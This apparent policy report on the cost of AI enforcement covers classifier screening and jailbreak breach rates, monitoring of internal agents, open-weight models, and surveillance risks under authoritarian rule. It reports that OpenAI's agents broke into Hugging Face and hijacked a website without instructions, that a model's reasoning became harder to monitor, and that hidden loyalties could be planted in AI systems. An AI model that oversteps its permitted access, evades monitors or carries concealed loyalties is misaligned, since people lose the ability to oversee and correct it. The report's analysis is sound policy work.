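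OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic's six evaluators would cost $1.2 million a year at $200,000 each, which is very little compared with what the company spends on compute. Thirty evaluators could cover all five laboratories for $6 million a year. AI can write and grade many of their tests, but even free software would save little, because someone still has to decide what to ask for and notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

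These evaluators depend on the company's permission. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and says legislation is needed to require them at every company. According to Stan, the six companies that agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors have also promised internal safety teams by 31 December and minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January. All of these measures are also voluntary.

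### Screening prompts and answers

Most people use the leading models through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can check every request. Anthropic does this with *classifiers*, AI models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

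The classifiers screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an automated test of 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. But the classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced both. They first replaced the classifier that read prompts alone with one that reads each answer together with its question. This caught more but cost 50% more than the system it replaced. They then added a cascade like the one for sanctions screening:

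cost per exchange = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

In the original cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of exchanges. If the second check uses 1 unit, the average per exchange was 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The latest system replaces the first check with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. For one mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The probe adds almost no compute and sends 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, so the average falls to 0.055 units. This eightfold reduction matches what Cunningham and colleagues measured.

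The table compares the four systems tested. The second column is an estimate that assumes the previous generation added the same 23% as the first published version.

| System | Added cost of computing | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 23% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Question and answer read together | 35% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 6.4% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
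| Probe and classifier | 0.8% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay about $8 million for the latest system, down from $230 million. Few other enforcement costs have fallen this much in a year with results as good or better.

The size of the saving depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction from the expensive second system, but the latest system costs about 29 times less than the previous generation. Refusals fell by more than 85% from the first published version but only by about a third from the previous generation, and the two systems in between refused slightly less than the latest one does.

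The last column is the weakest evidence. Anthropic paid people to look for methods of getting detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each such method counts as a serious breach. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and one in 198,000 against the latest system. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 breaches on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The latest system is probably at least as hard to break, but one breach is too little data to show how much harder it is. The breach rate also doesn't measure the share of attacks that the system catches. On a fixed set of about 7,000 past attempts, about 1.4% succeeded against the best probe working alone, but real attackers can learn from their failures and try something new.

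Screening avoids most of the follow-up costs that banks face, because the software can refuse a request without anyone investigating. If a service handled a billion exchanges a day, the latest system would refuse 500,000 of them, and nearly all would be false alarms because hardly anyone is building a weapon. Investigating each one at $76, the lower estimate for a bank's desk investigation, would cost about $14 billion a year. An automatic refusal costs the developer almost nothing. It does inconvenience the customer, but a chemistry student who has to rephrase a question loses much less than someone whose bank closes their account.

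These results may not carry over to other rules on use. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are unusual in any context, but a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know who is sending the email and whether its claims are true.

### Knowing the customer

A classifier can't reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher's question about a virus from a terrorist's, so a developer may want to check who is asking. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

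Such checks cost much less when software does them than when people do. At a hypothetical price of $2 each, automated checks on 100 million customers would cost $200 million. If a person spent $76 worth of time on each customer, the total would be $7.6 billion. A developer could instead reserve careful checks for customers who want a model with fewer restrictions. Vetting 10,000 biology laboratories at $817 each, the higher estimate for a bank's investigation, would cost $8.2 million.

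Determined customers can get around identity checks. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, with the aim of training their own. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked unremarkable individually. Anthropic had to compare accounts to see the pattern, and AI makes that kind of work cheaper.

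Published figures on bans are a better measure of how much enforcement happens than of how well it works. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began reporting on them in February 2024. Nobody knows how many it missed, so the share it caught is also unknown. A rising number of bans could mean better detection or more abuse. It would help if developers also reported how many banned customers appealed and how many won, because that would give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken.

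*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check who their large customers are and refuse to run unlicensed models. It compares them to banks and airlines, which already have to verify identities, keep records and turn some people away. The billing and technical data cloud companies already have would probably be enough to estimate how much computing power a customer used and to distinguish training from ordinary use. But without access to the customer's code and data, the companies couldn't tell what data went into a model or whether the customer had run a required safety test.

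Heim and colleagues' main example was an American order that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers, but it has since been revoked. Their plan also covers only customers who use enough compute to work at the frontier. This limits the number of customers to monitor and protects everyone else's privacy, but it leaves out anyone who rents a few chips to run an existing model.

### Watching AI agents inside the developer

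Developers also use their own models internally, often as agents that write code and run experiments for hours. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in belonged to OpenAI, so no check on customers could have prevented it. A developer can have another model monitor what its agents write and do, and alert a person when something looks wrong.

At July list prices, using GPT-5.6 Luna to monitor everything a GPT-5.5 agent reads and writes would add roughly 14% to the cost of running the agent, assuming it reads ten tokens for every token it writes. For each million tokens the agent writes, the developer pays $30 for the writing and $50 for the reading, and Luna could read all 11 million tokens for $11. If the monitor read only what the agent wrote, it would add just over 1%, but it might lack the context to determine why the agent did something. A cascade could reduce the cost of the fuller check,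 as it did for classifiers.

Coverage is as important as price, because the developer has to connect the monitor to everything its agents do. METR's October 2026 review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in OpenAI's coverage. Two outside researchers did the testing in three weeks, which was possible only because OpenAI gave them deep access. At $200,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $23,000, which seems a low price for finding weaknesses in a system that monitors a company's most capable models. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

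Cheap monitors also help less if agents become harder to understand. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than earlier models but also harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning reveals less of what it is doing, a monitor can read all of it and still miss the problem. Paying for a better monitor may not help, because the information isn't in the text.

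Even when a monitor works, the developer sees its alerts first and may prefer not to disclose them. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. A law that requires incident reports can give a company a reason to disclose if it expects somebody to find out. Embedded evaluators make discovery more likely because they can read the alerts themselves.

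### When anyone can download the model

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A developer can do this with a model on its own servers, but not with an open-weight model, because anybody who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

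The other checks fail for the same reason. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out the classifier and doesn't have to show identification. They can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing requests, which takes far less computing than the original training. Anthropic can update its classifiers for every customer the same day researchers find a new way around them, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

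An enforcer is left with three places to act: before the developer publishes the model, on the chips that run it, or on the people who use it. The table estimates the cost of each, using figures from earlier in the report. The estimate for chips assumes that 100,000 customers rent enough computing power to run a large model and that a cloud company spends $817 a year checking each one. The estimate for people is the cost of reading everyone's messages plus the cost of following up false alarms.

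| Where the enforcer acts | What it checks | Cost per year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 50 models | $8 million | Models published abroad |
| On the chips | 100,000 cloud customers | $82 million | Privately owned machines |
| On the users | 340 million people | $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion | Encrypted messages and anything done offline |

Testing before release is by far the cheapest option, but testers of open-weight models get only one chance. They have to consider what the model could do after other people have removed its safeguards and connected it to tools that don't exist yet. This takes longer than testing a model that will stay on its developer's servers, so the $8 million is probably too low for open-weight models. Even at ten times that amount, testing would cost only about as much as checking cloud customers.

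A developer could make the testers' job easier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This safeguard would survive the model's publication better than a classifier would, although a user could still find the material elsewhere and give it to the model.

The bigger weakness is that an American law binds only developers under American jurisdiction. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models. The United States could forbid American websites to host a model that failed its tests, but people could download it from a foreign one. Controlling open weights before release therefore requires an international agreement, or at least similar laws in the few countries whose companies can train such models.

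Controls on chips work better against training models than against running them. The checks that Baker and colleagues propose cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they deliberately exclude smaller activities. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips. A server with eight H100s, which costs about $240,000, can run many large open-weight models, and smaller models fit on a home computer. Chip controls could still limit how many copies someone runs at once, which would constrain a fraud operation that needs thousands of agents but not a person who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

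Watching users is the most expensive and intrusive approach. Reading their messages would also miss a lot, because a person can ask a downloaded model for help without sending a message to anyone. To detect this, the government would need reporting software on every computer that could run the model, and people who wanted to misuse the model could remove the software or use an old computer without it.

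Restricting publication also helps only for a limited time, because other groups will be able to build an equivalent model as training gets cheaper. A developer could at first offer a new model only through its own servers, then publish the weights once defences are ready or the capability is common.

### Openness as a check on power

Since approval before release is much cheaper than the alternatives, a government could be tempted to ban open weights altogether. People would then have to use AI through a few companies that can read their requests and cut them off. A government that wanted to see or block those requests would only have to pressure those companies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

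In June, people lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable because of export controls. No order could have taken away an open-weight model that they had already downloaded. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and let a journalist or opposition party use AI without sending private material to a company.

Open weights help governments too. Patel's estimate for watching every camera in America assumes an open-weight model, which has no supplier who could refuse to take part, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Open weights also don't give everyone equal power. If a ministry has 100,000 chips and its critics have ten, both can run the same model, but the ministry can run about 10,000 times as many copies.

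Open weights are therefore a better defence against companies and officials who control access than against a state with its own data centres. They matter most for ordinary capabilities such as writing, translation, coding and analysing documents, which make up nearly everything people use AI for. The case for withholding weights is strongest for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a single malicious user would be enough and nobody could recall the model after its release. A rule limited to such models would leave most open-weight models unrestricted, provided the officials who test models can't easily widen the definition of "dangerous".

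## Whether cheap enforcement could entrench an authoritarian government

The officials who decide which AI models are dangerous may one day answer to a government that wants to stay in power permanently. A government is *entrenched* when no election, revolt or defection can remove it. Some researchers fear that AI could make entrenchment possible, and opponents of AI controls fear that the systems used to enforce those controls would contribute to it.

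A ruler needs many people to watch and coerce everyone else. Those people must be paid, and they can refuse orders or change sides. If AI takes over their work, repression becomes cheaper, and also safer for the ruler because fewer people are in a position to stop it.

The cost figures support the first of these claims. East Germany employed one Stasi officer for every 176 residents, while a cheap model can read a year of one person's messages for about three dollars. But the claim about safety matters more, because dictators who could afford large security services have still fallen.

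### Guards who can refuse

Suppose a plan to cancel an election depends on 1,000 officials keeping quiet, and each has a 1% chance of talking. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With 100 officials it is about 37%, and with ten it is about 90%. Real officials don't decide independently, since fear may silence all of them or one refusal may encourage others. Still, a ruler who needs only ten people runs a much lower risk of a leak.

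*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models how relying on a security agency to stop opponents from organising can hurt a ruler. The agents can enrich themselves through "politics", using their influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", which brings them money without reducing the ruler's share.

In the model, the ruler and his agents both do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when the agents can profit only through politics and not through corruption. This holds even though corrupt agents take nothing from the ruler, because corruption distorts their incentives. Roughly speaking, agents who are busy collecting bribes have less reason to protect the ruler by looking for plotters than agents whose income comes from his gains.

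This makes it harder to estimate a regime's strength from its budget. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows with another model that higher security spending can go with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems get worse. Software doesn't take bribes, so a ruler who replaced officers with AI might spend less and repress more. People who track security budgets for signs of danger could then mistake the drop in spending for a drop in repression.

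Officials also have power because they know things their superiors don't. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes how some can tell which protests they will be unable to control, and how this knowledge gives them room to defy orders. A police chief who doesn't want to arrest his neighbours can report that the crowd was too large. That excuse becomes risky if his superiors in the capital use AI to analyse the same camera footage and messages he sees.

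In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizing power as well as keeping it. They describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could make its AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or ministry later adopts. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at things like hacking, planning and weapons design. They are reasoning about systems that can replace human experts and soldiers, so we can't infer much from their scenarios about what today's AI could do on its own.

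A ruler would also have to trust the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because nobody can put an AI agent on trial or in jail. An agent that can't be deterred by punishment could undermine the regime. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a dictator would not want soldiers that acted without orders.

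But a ruler doesn't need to punish an AI agent if he can retrain or delete it, which he can't do to a general. The harder problem is finding out which agents are disloyal before they act. *Algorithmic A-Legality* also predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens, but these citizens would have less leverage, because a strike can't do much harm to a state that no longer needs their work.

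### When both sides get the technology

Protesters use technology too. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government and an opposition group that both benefit from it. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into *preventive repression*, which means stopping opponents before they can organise. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government falls only if it fails to prevent the opposition from organising and the opposition then succeeds:

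chance of falling = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

S(r) is the chance that the repression works, and G(p) is the chance that an opposition, once organised, brings down the government. Better technology, t, makes it easier for both sides to exert effort.

Dragu and Lupu find that better technology always leads to more preventive repression. This happens even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more dissent and acts earlier. The opposition may put in more or less effort, because organising becomes easier but also more likely to fail.

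A simple version shows what this does to the government's chance of falling. Dragu and Lupu set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and give repression a cost of r² ÷ 2t. If organising has a matching cost of p² ÷ 2t, each side's best choice is:

r = t × p and p = t × (1 − r)

Solving these together gives r = t² ÷ (1 + t²) and p = t ÷ (1 + t²). In the last column of the table, the opposition's cost stays fixed at p² ÷ 2, so only the government benefits from better technology.

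| Technology, t | Chance that repression works | Chance of falling, both sides benefit | Chance of falling, only the government benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 22% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 32% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% | 11% |
| 4 | 94% | 1.4% | 4% |

When both sides benefit, the government's position first weakens, then improves. Social media may have followed this pattern. It helped people organise the Arab Spring before governments learned to use it for monitoring. The percentages apply only to this example because they depend on the chosen cost functions.

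Tools that help only the government make it more secure from the start. Facial recognition comes close to being such a tool, because protesters have little use for it. Language models can help protesters write leaflets and translate appeals, but their ability to read millions of private messages is useful mainly to someone with access to those messages.

The last two rows also show that, at high levels of technology, the opposition does worse when it shares in the benefits, because the government responds to the opposition's greater potential with even more repression. This result may not hold under other assumptions. The model also leaves out generals and ministers who might overthrow the ruler.

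### Control through reputation

A government can also make people obey by damaging their reputations. In *Digital Dystopia*, the economist Jean Tirole analyses a public score that combines ordinary good conduct, such as paying debts, with political obedience. Strangers check the score to find out whether they are dealing with a cheat. They can't tell whether a low score is due to cheating or dissent, so they treat dissenters as they would cheats.

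Soft control works best in a population that is already docile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a town of 1,000 people blacklists 100 cheats and ten honest dissenters. Anyone who meets a blacklisted stranger will think there is a 91% chance (100 ÷ 110) that he is a cheat. If the town instead blacklists 300 honest dissenters along with the 100 cheats, that chance falls to 25% (100 ÷ 400), and being on the list is no longer very shameful.

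Tirole finds that a social score also works better where people mostly deal with strangers. Friends and relatives know who is honest, so they can ignore the score. The government can weaken these ties by lowering the score of anybody who associates with a dissenter, which gives people a reason to drop friends who dissent, as many did in East Germany. AI makes this cheaper because it can work out who knows whom from cameras, calls and social media.

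Scoring costs little compared with prison and attracts less criticism from abroad. But Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and doesn't claim that such systems have already had these effects on a large scale.

His model also assumes that a public score makes people behave better towards each other, which needs testing. The Rotterdam School of Management describes three preregistered experiments, with more than 2,400 participants, in which the researcher Genevsky tested how people behave when they can see each other's social credit scores. In a game where players could contribute to a shared pot, cooperation fell once scores became visible. People with high scores became less cooperative, especially with low-scoring partners. This is evidence against the assumption, but the reduced cooperation with low scorers resembles the shunning that makes political scores effective.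 A game played for small sums can't show whether people would give up their politics to protect a score.

### What permanence would require

Lower risk for a ruler doesn't amount to permanence. If a government has the same chance q of falling every year, the time after which it has even odds of still being there is:

years = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − q)

A government with a 5% chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 14 years. At 0.5%, that rises to 138 years. To have even odds of lasting a millennium, a government would have to keep its yearly risk below about 0.07% under dozens of successive rulers.

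Surveillance of the public removes only part of an authoritarian leader's risk of losing power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise removed 62, or 20%, and assassination or foreign intervention removed the rest.

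If a ruler had a 5% chance of losing power each year and eliminated the fifth of that risk that comes from the public, the time until he had even odds of having lost power would rise only from 14 years to 17. This probably understates the benefit, because protests often give coup plotters an opportunity. Svolik also counted the fall of leaders rather than regimes, and many coups replace one dictator with another without ending the regime. Still, a ruler who wants to stay in power forever has to watch his colleagues at least as closely as the public.

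In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined why the most controlling regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. He attributed much of this to succession, because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system. Richer and freer countries also undermined belief in it. Caplan therefore worried about technology that could solve the succession problem and about a world government, which would leave no other countries to compare it with.

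He put a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on the existence of other countries.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a possible answer to the succession problem in 2022. An institution run by AI with human-level abilities wouldn't age. It could store its goals digitally, use copies to correct errors, and restore an earlier version of a system that had drifted. AI police could enforce those goals and watch each other. The three argued that if such an institution also had no serious military rival, it could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer.

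The claim is about what would be technically possible. Someone would first have to build AI that reliably pursues a fixed goal, which nobody can yet do, and then gain lasting superiority over every rival. Cheap surveillance makes neither of these much easier, though it might help a ruler stay in power long enough to attempt them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI already helps governments prevent unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition companies.

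They first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy the technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events in a quarter, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

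Testing whether the technology works is harder, because places prone to unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When protests are happening elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a particular city protest too. The researchers therefore compared how much weather that favours protest increased protests in cities with more facial recognition and in cities with less.

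In a city with one standard deviation more of the technology, the response was about a quarter smaller. For facial recognition combined with cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought. This suggests that the effect came from analysing the footage, and the cost of analysis is the term in the cost formula that AI lowers.

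The size of the effect is uncertain. With all controls for local conditions included, the 95% interval for facial recognition alone runs from about 2% to 54%. Agencies that bought the technology also hired fewer police a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. That fits the theory that AI replaces people, although a desk officer can still leak information or refuse orders.

Companies benefited as well. Two years after its first contract with a security agency in an area with unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which repression funds innovation that makes further repression more effective.

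The study measures local unrest each quarter, in a country whose government was never close to falling. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. Their data also end before modern language models appeared, which can read what people write as well as recognise their faces.

### Arresting a few instead of pleasing everyone

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the premise that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions for fear of punishment. A government that can't identify its committed opponents can spend money on things that please everybody, such as welfare and farming. This wins over moderate critics, and the committed opponents can't organise much without those moderates. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper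 than this spending.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that the Chinese government approved in 2001. The project built population databases, tools for tracking identity cards, internet monitoring and later street cameras. It reached counties at different times, so Xu could compare how spending and arrests changed in counties that had the system and counties that didn't yet. Surveillance led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists, and less spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

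A rough calculation shows why a government might choose surveillance over buying support. Suppose a county has a million people, including 1,000 committed opponents, and that keeping everybody content costs $50 per person, or $50 million a year. Reading everyone's messages costs $2.8 million. If the software catches 90% of the opponents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 10,890 names. Investigating each one at $817 costs $8.9 million, which brings the total to $11.7 million, less than a quarter of the cost of buying support.

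But 9,990 of those names, or 92%, belong to people who were no threat. A government that arrests them all will create new enemies, and one that investigates them properly needs investigators it can trust. The government has also stopped paying for the services that kept the moderates quiet. Xu's results show that surveillance can make a government less dependent on public support, but not what happens decades later to a government that has neglected that support. His theory is also about dictatorships that are already stable, so it can't explain how they became stable.

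### The people behind the cameras

Chinese surveillance still relies on many people. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that its strength comes mainly from labour and the Communist Party's organisation, with technology as an addition. Party branches operate in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, and police keep lists of people who need special attention. Pei estimates from local governments' figures that around 1% of the population, or about 14 million people, act as informers. East Germany's 180,000 informers were also about 1% of its population.

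Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*. This is consistent with Beraja and colleagues, since facial recognition can help a system that still depends on people. But it means a dictator can't acquire China's system just by importing its cameras, because the system also needs informers who hear what people say over dinner and officials who can knock on doors. AI will reduce the number of analysts much sooner than it replaces informers or officials.

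The effects of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimates of the risk. We would expect this if cameras record violations but officials rarely act on them. A government that uses AI to respond to more violations might sustain the effect.

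People seem to mind digital surveillance less than informers, though, since an informer could be a friend. In a talk on his experiments in China, Xu (2022) reported that both deter people from taking part in politics, but that digital surveillance is less intrusive and can therefore expand without much resistance.

Public resistance depends partly on what people think the system is for. A book excerpt from the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "dictator's digital dilemma", in which leaders who want digital repression also have to consider public backlash and their reputation. A government could avoid some backlash by presenting the system as protection against dangerous AI. Chen and Zhan (2025) designed the survey experiments in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* around this possibility, asking how knowing that the state intends to control them affects people's acceptance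 of measures such as public cameras.

### Why the Stasi could not save East Germany

In October 1989 the Stasi had more than 91,000 employees, and East Germany was collapsing. The Stasi knew a good deal about the opposition. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities had armed forces ready but didn't order them to shoot. The Soviet Union had made clear that it wouldn't send troops to rescue the regime. Within ten days, Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him.

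Better analysis would not have changed much of this. The leaders lacked the will to use force and had lost their foreign protector. By then the economy was failing and thousands of people were leaving through Hungary. In terms of the cost formula, the Stasi's problem was the response. A language model that summarised its files would have helped the leaders understand that they were losing power, but not helped them prevent it.

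AI could make a difference to a similar crisis if it carried out the response. Armed drones under the ruler's control would replace commanders who, like the one in Leipzig, could hesitate, consult others and think about what would happen to them afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore gives more reason to worry about an authoritarian government's durability than anything in the Stasi's history, but the technology it requires is far removed from facial recognition cameras.

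The Stasi did lasting damage. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared heavily and lightly watched areas after reunification, and found that those with more spies had lower trust, lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. Distrust may protect a regime, because people who don't trust their neighbours will hesitate to organise with them, but it may also weaken the economy that pays for the police. The study can't show which effect is larger, because it only measures outcomes after the government fell. If Xu is right that cameras offend people less than informers do, digital surveillance might do less damage of this kind.

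### What AI controls would add

Governments can already use AI for repression, so a fair test of AI controls is what they would add to that ability. One route to harm is *function creep*, the use of a monitoring system beyond its approved purpose. The Stasi, for example, used the Interior Ministry's database of citizens in this way.

AI systems in democracies can also have features that enable authoritarian practices. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use. They found these features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ a lot between political systems. They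 include taking administrative data for policing or political punishment, and staff ignoring rules meant to keep a human in charge.

Sania and colleagues also found that splitting a system among many organisations doesn't necessarily make it safer, because each can leave responsibility to the others. This could easily happen with AI controls if chip makers, cloud companies and developers each did part of the checking. However, they chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so their study can't show how often a more limited system, such as a register of chips, turns into something worse.

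The cost formula explains why function creep is so tempting. Once a government has paid the fixed cost, passed the laws and obtained the data, a second use costs very little. Suppose it already has GPT-5.6 Luna read the messages of 340 million people every day to look for weapon plots. Adding another 500 tokens of instructions a day, to look for critics of the president as well, would cost:

500 × 365 × 340 million × $1 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $62 million a year

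That is 18 cents a person, not counting any follow-up. Nobody would have to install anything, and outsiders might not notice the change.

A system for inspecting data centres could not be made to list the president's critics just by adding an instruction, because its register of chips contains company names, addresses and serial numbers. The 500-site system in the earlier estimate needs about 250 specialists to read code and logs, whereas a country the size of the United States would need 1.9 million secret policemen to match the Stasi relative to population. Tools and staff could still move from inspection to political policing, but a political police force can buy a language model from the same supplier and would gain little from people who know about chip utilisation.

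Data centres also run chatbots, so if an inspector re-runs a sample of that work, it may contain customers' private conversations. An inspectorate that insists on seeing everything a data centre does would therefore be surveilling people too.

Controls on models carry a different danger. Licensing could leave the strongest AI with a few companies that a government can pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but a company that needs the government's approval for its next model would find it harder to refuse. Officials who test models before release also learn what the models can do before the public does, and a government could use a model itself while keeping it from everyone else.

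The companies could abuse their position too. Tirole shows that a private platform could obtain favours from politicians by choosing which facts about them to publicise, much as an autocrat uses a social score. With open competition, another platform could publish what the first one left out. A licensing system that kept out competitors would remove that check.

However, surveillance is getting cheaper with or without AI controls. A government that wants to read messages needs access to the messages and a model, and it can download the model. Refusing to register chips would not stop it, and the cost of monitoring camera footage would fall just as fast without registration.

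Leaving AI uncontrolled could also help somebody seize power. The hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe are hard to detect from outside a company, and an executive who planned to use them wouldn't disclose them. Outside testers with access to the models and the people who train them might find them. A chip register could reveal that a ministry or billionaire had assembled a large secret cluster. These controls help only if the enforcers are independent of whoever is trying to take over, which is least likely when a president is trying to stay in office.

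### How risky each kind of control is

The ratings here are judgements of how much a control would add to a repressive government's power, not of how likely such a government is to arise or last.

| Target | What a repressive government would gain | What it could do anyway | How the control could hinder a takeover | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners and locations of large clusters | Use power, customs and sales records | Reveals secret clusters | Low |
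| Models | A veto over releases, early access, and leverage over a few companies | Threaten companies with other laws | Testers might find hidden loyalties | Medium |
| People | Messages, identities and lists of suspects | Buy data and watch cameras | Might expose a few plotters | High |

The low risk rating for chip controls applies only to registers and inspections of large sites. A remote switch would raise the risk, because a government could use it to disable the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party. Representative Foster's planned licence for every connected advanced chip could give a government similar power, depending on who can withdraw the licence and for what reason. Falling thresholds would raise the risk further, because a rule that eventually covered home computers would involve watching people.

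For models, the rating depends on how many companies can get approval and how narrow the grounds for refusal are. Testing every company's model for help with biological weapons adds little to a government's power. The government gains much more power if officials can apply an unpublished standard as they like, or if any rule lets it keep a model it has forbidden to everyone else. Independent testers could also expose a plot to seize power, so a good system might reduce the risk of a takeover, but a bad one could increase it considerably.

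Controls on people get the highest risk rating because they create what a political police force needs. Screening by developers is less dangerous than a government database, as long as the software refuses requests without recording who made them. Watching only AI researchers would still be dangerous, because many of the people best placed to notice an AI-enabled coup and warn others are among them.

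The risk also depends on the country. China's government already has cameras, informers and access to messages, so an international inspection of its data centres would add little to its control over its citizens. The same rule would be riskier in a democracy if enforcing it required new powers over people, because a future government would inherit those powers and the data already collected.

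## Limits that can be built into an enforcement system

A future government can inherit only the data and powers that an earlier one created. The designers of an enforcement system can therefore make later misuse harder by restricting what the system records, which queries it can run, and who must approve its use. Each restriction has drawbacks, and a determined government can get around most of them.

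### Recording chips instead of people

The simplest limit is to leave people out of the database. A law could restrict a chip register to serial numbers, corporate owners and addresses. This protects against function creep better than a rule about how officials may use the data, because officials can't misuse records they don't have. The enforcer loses some evidence, since such a register can't show who used the chips or what for.

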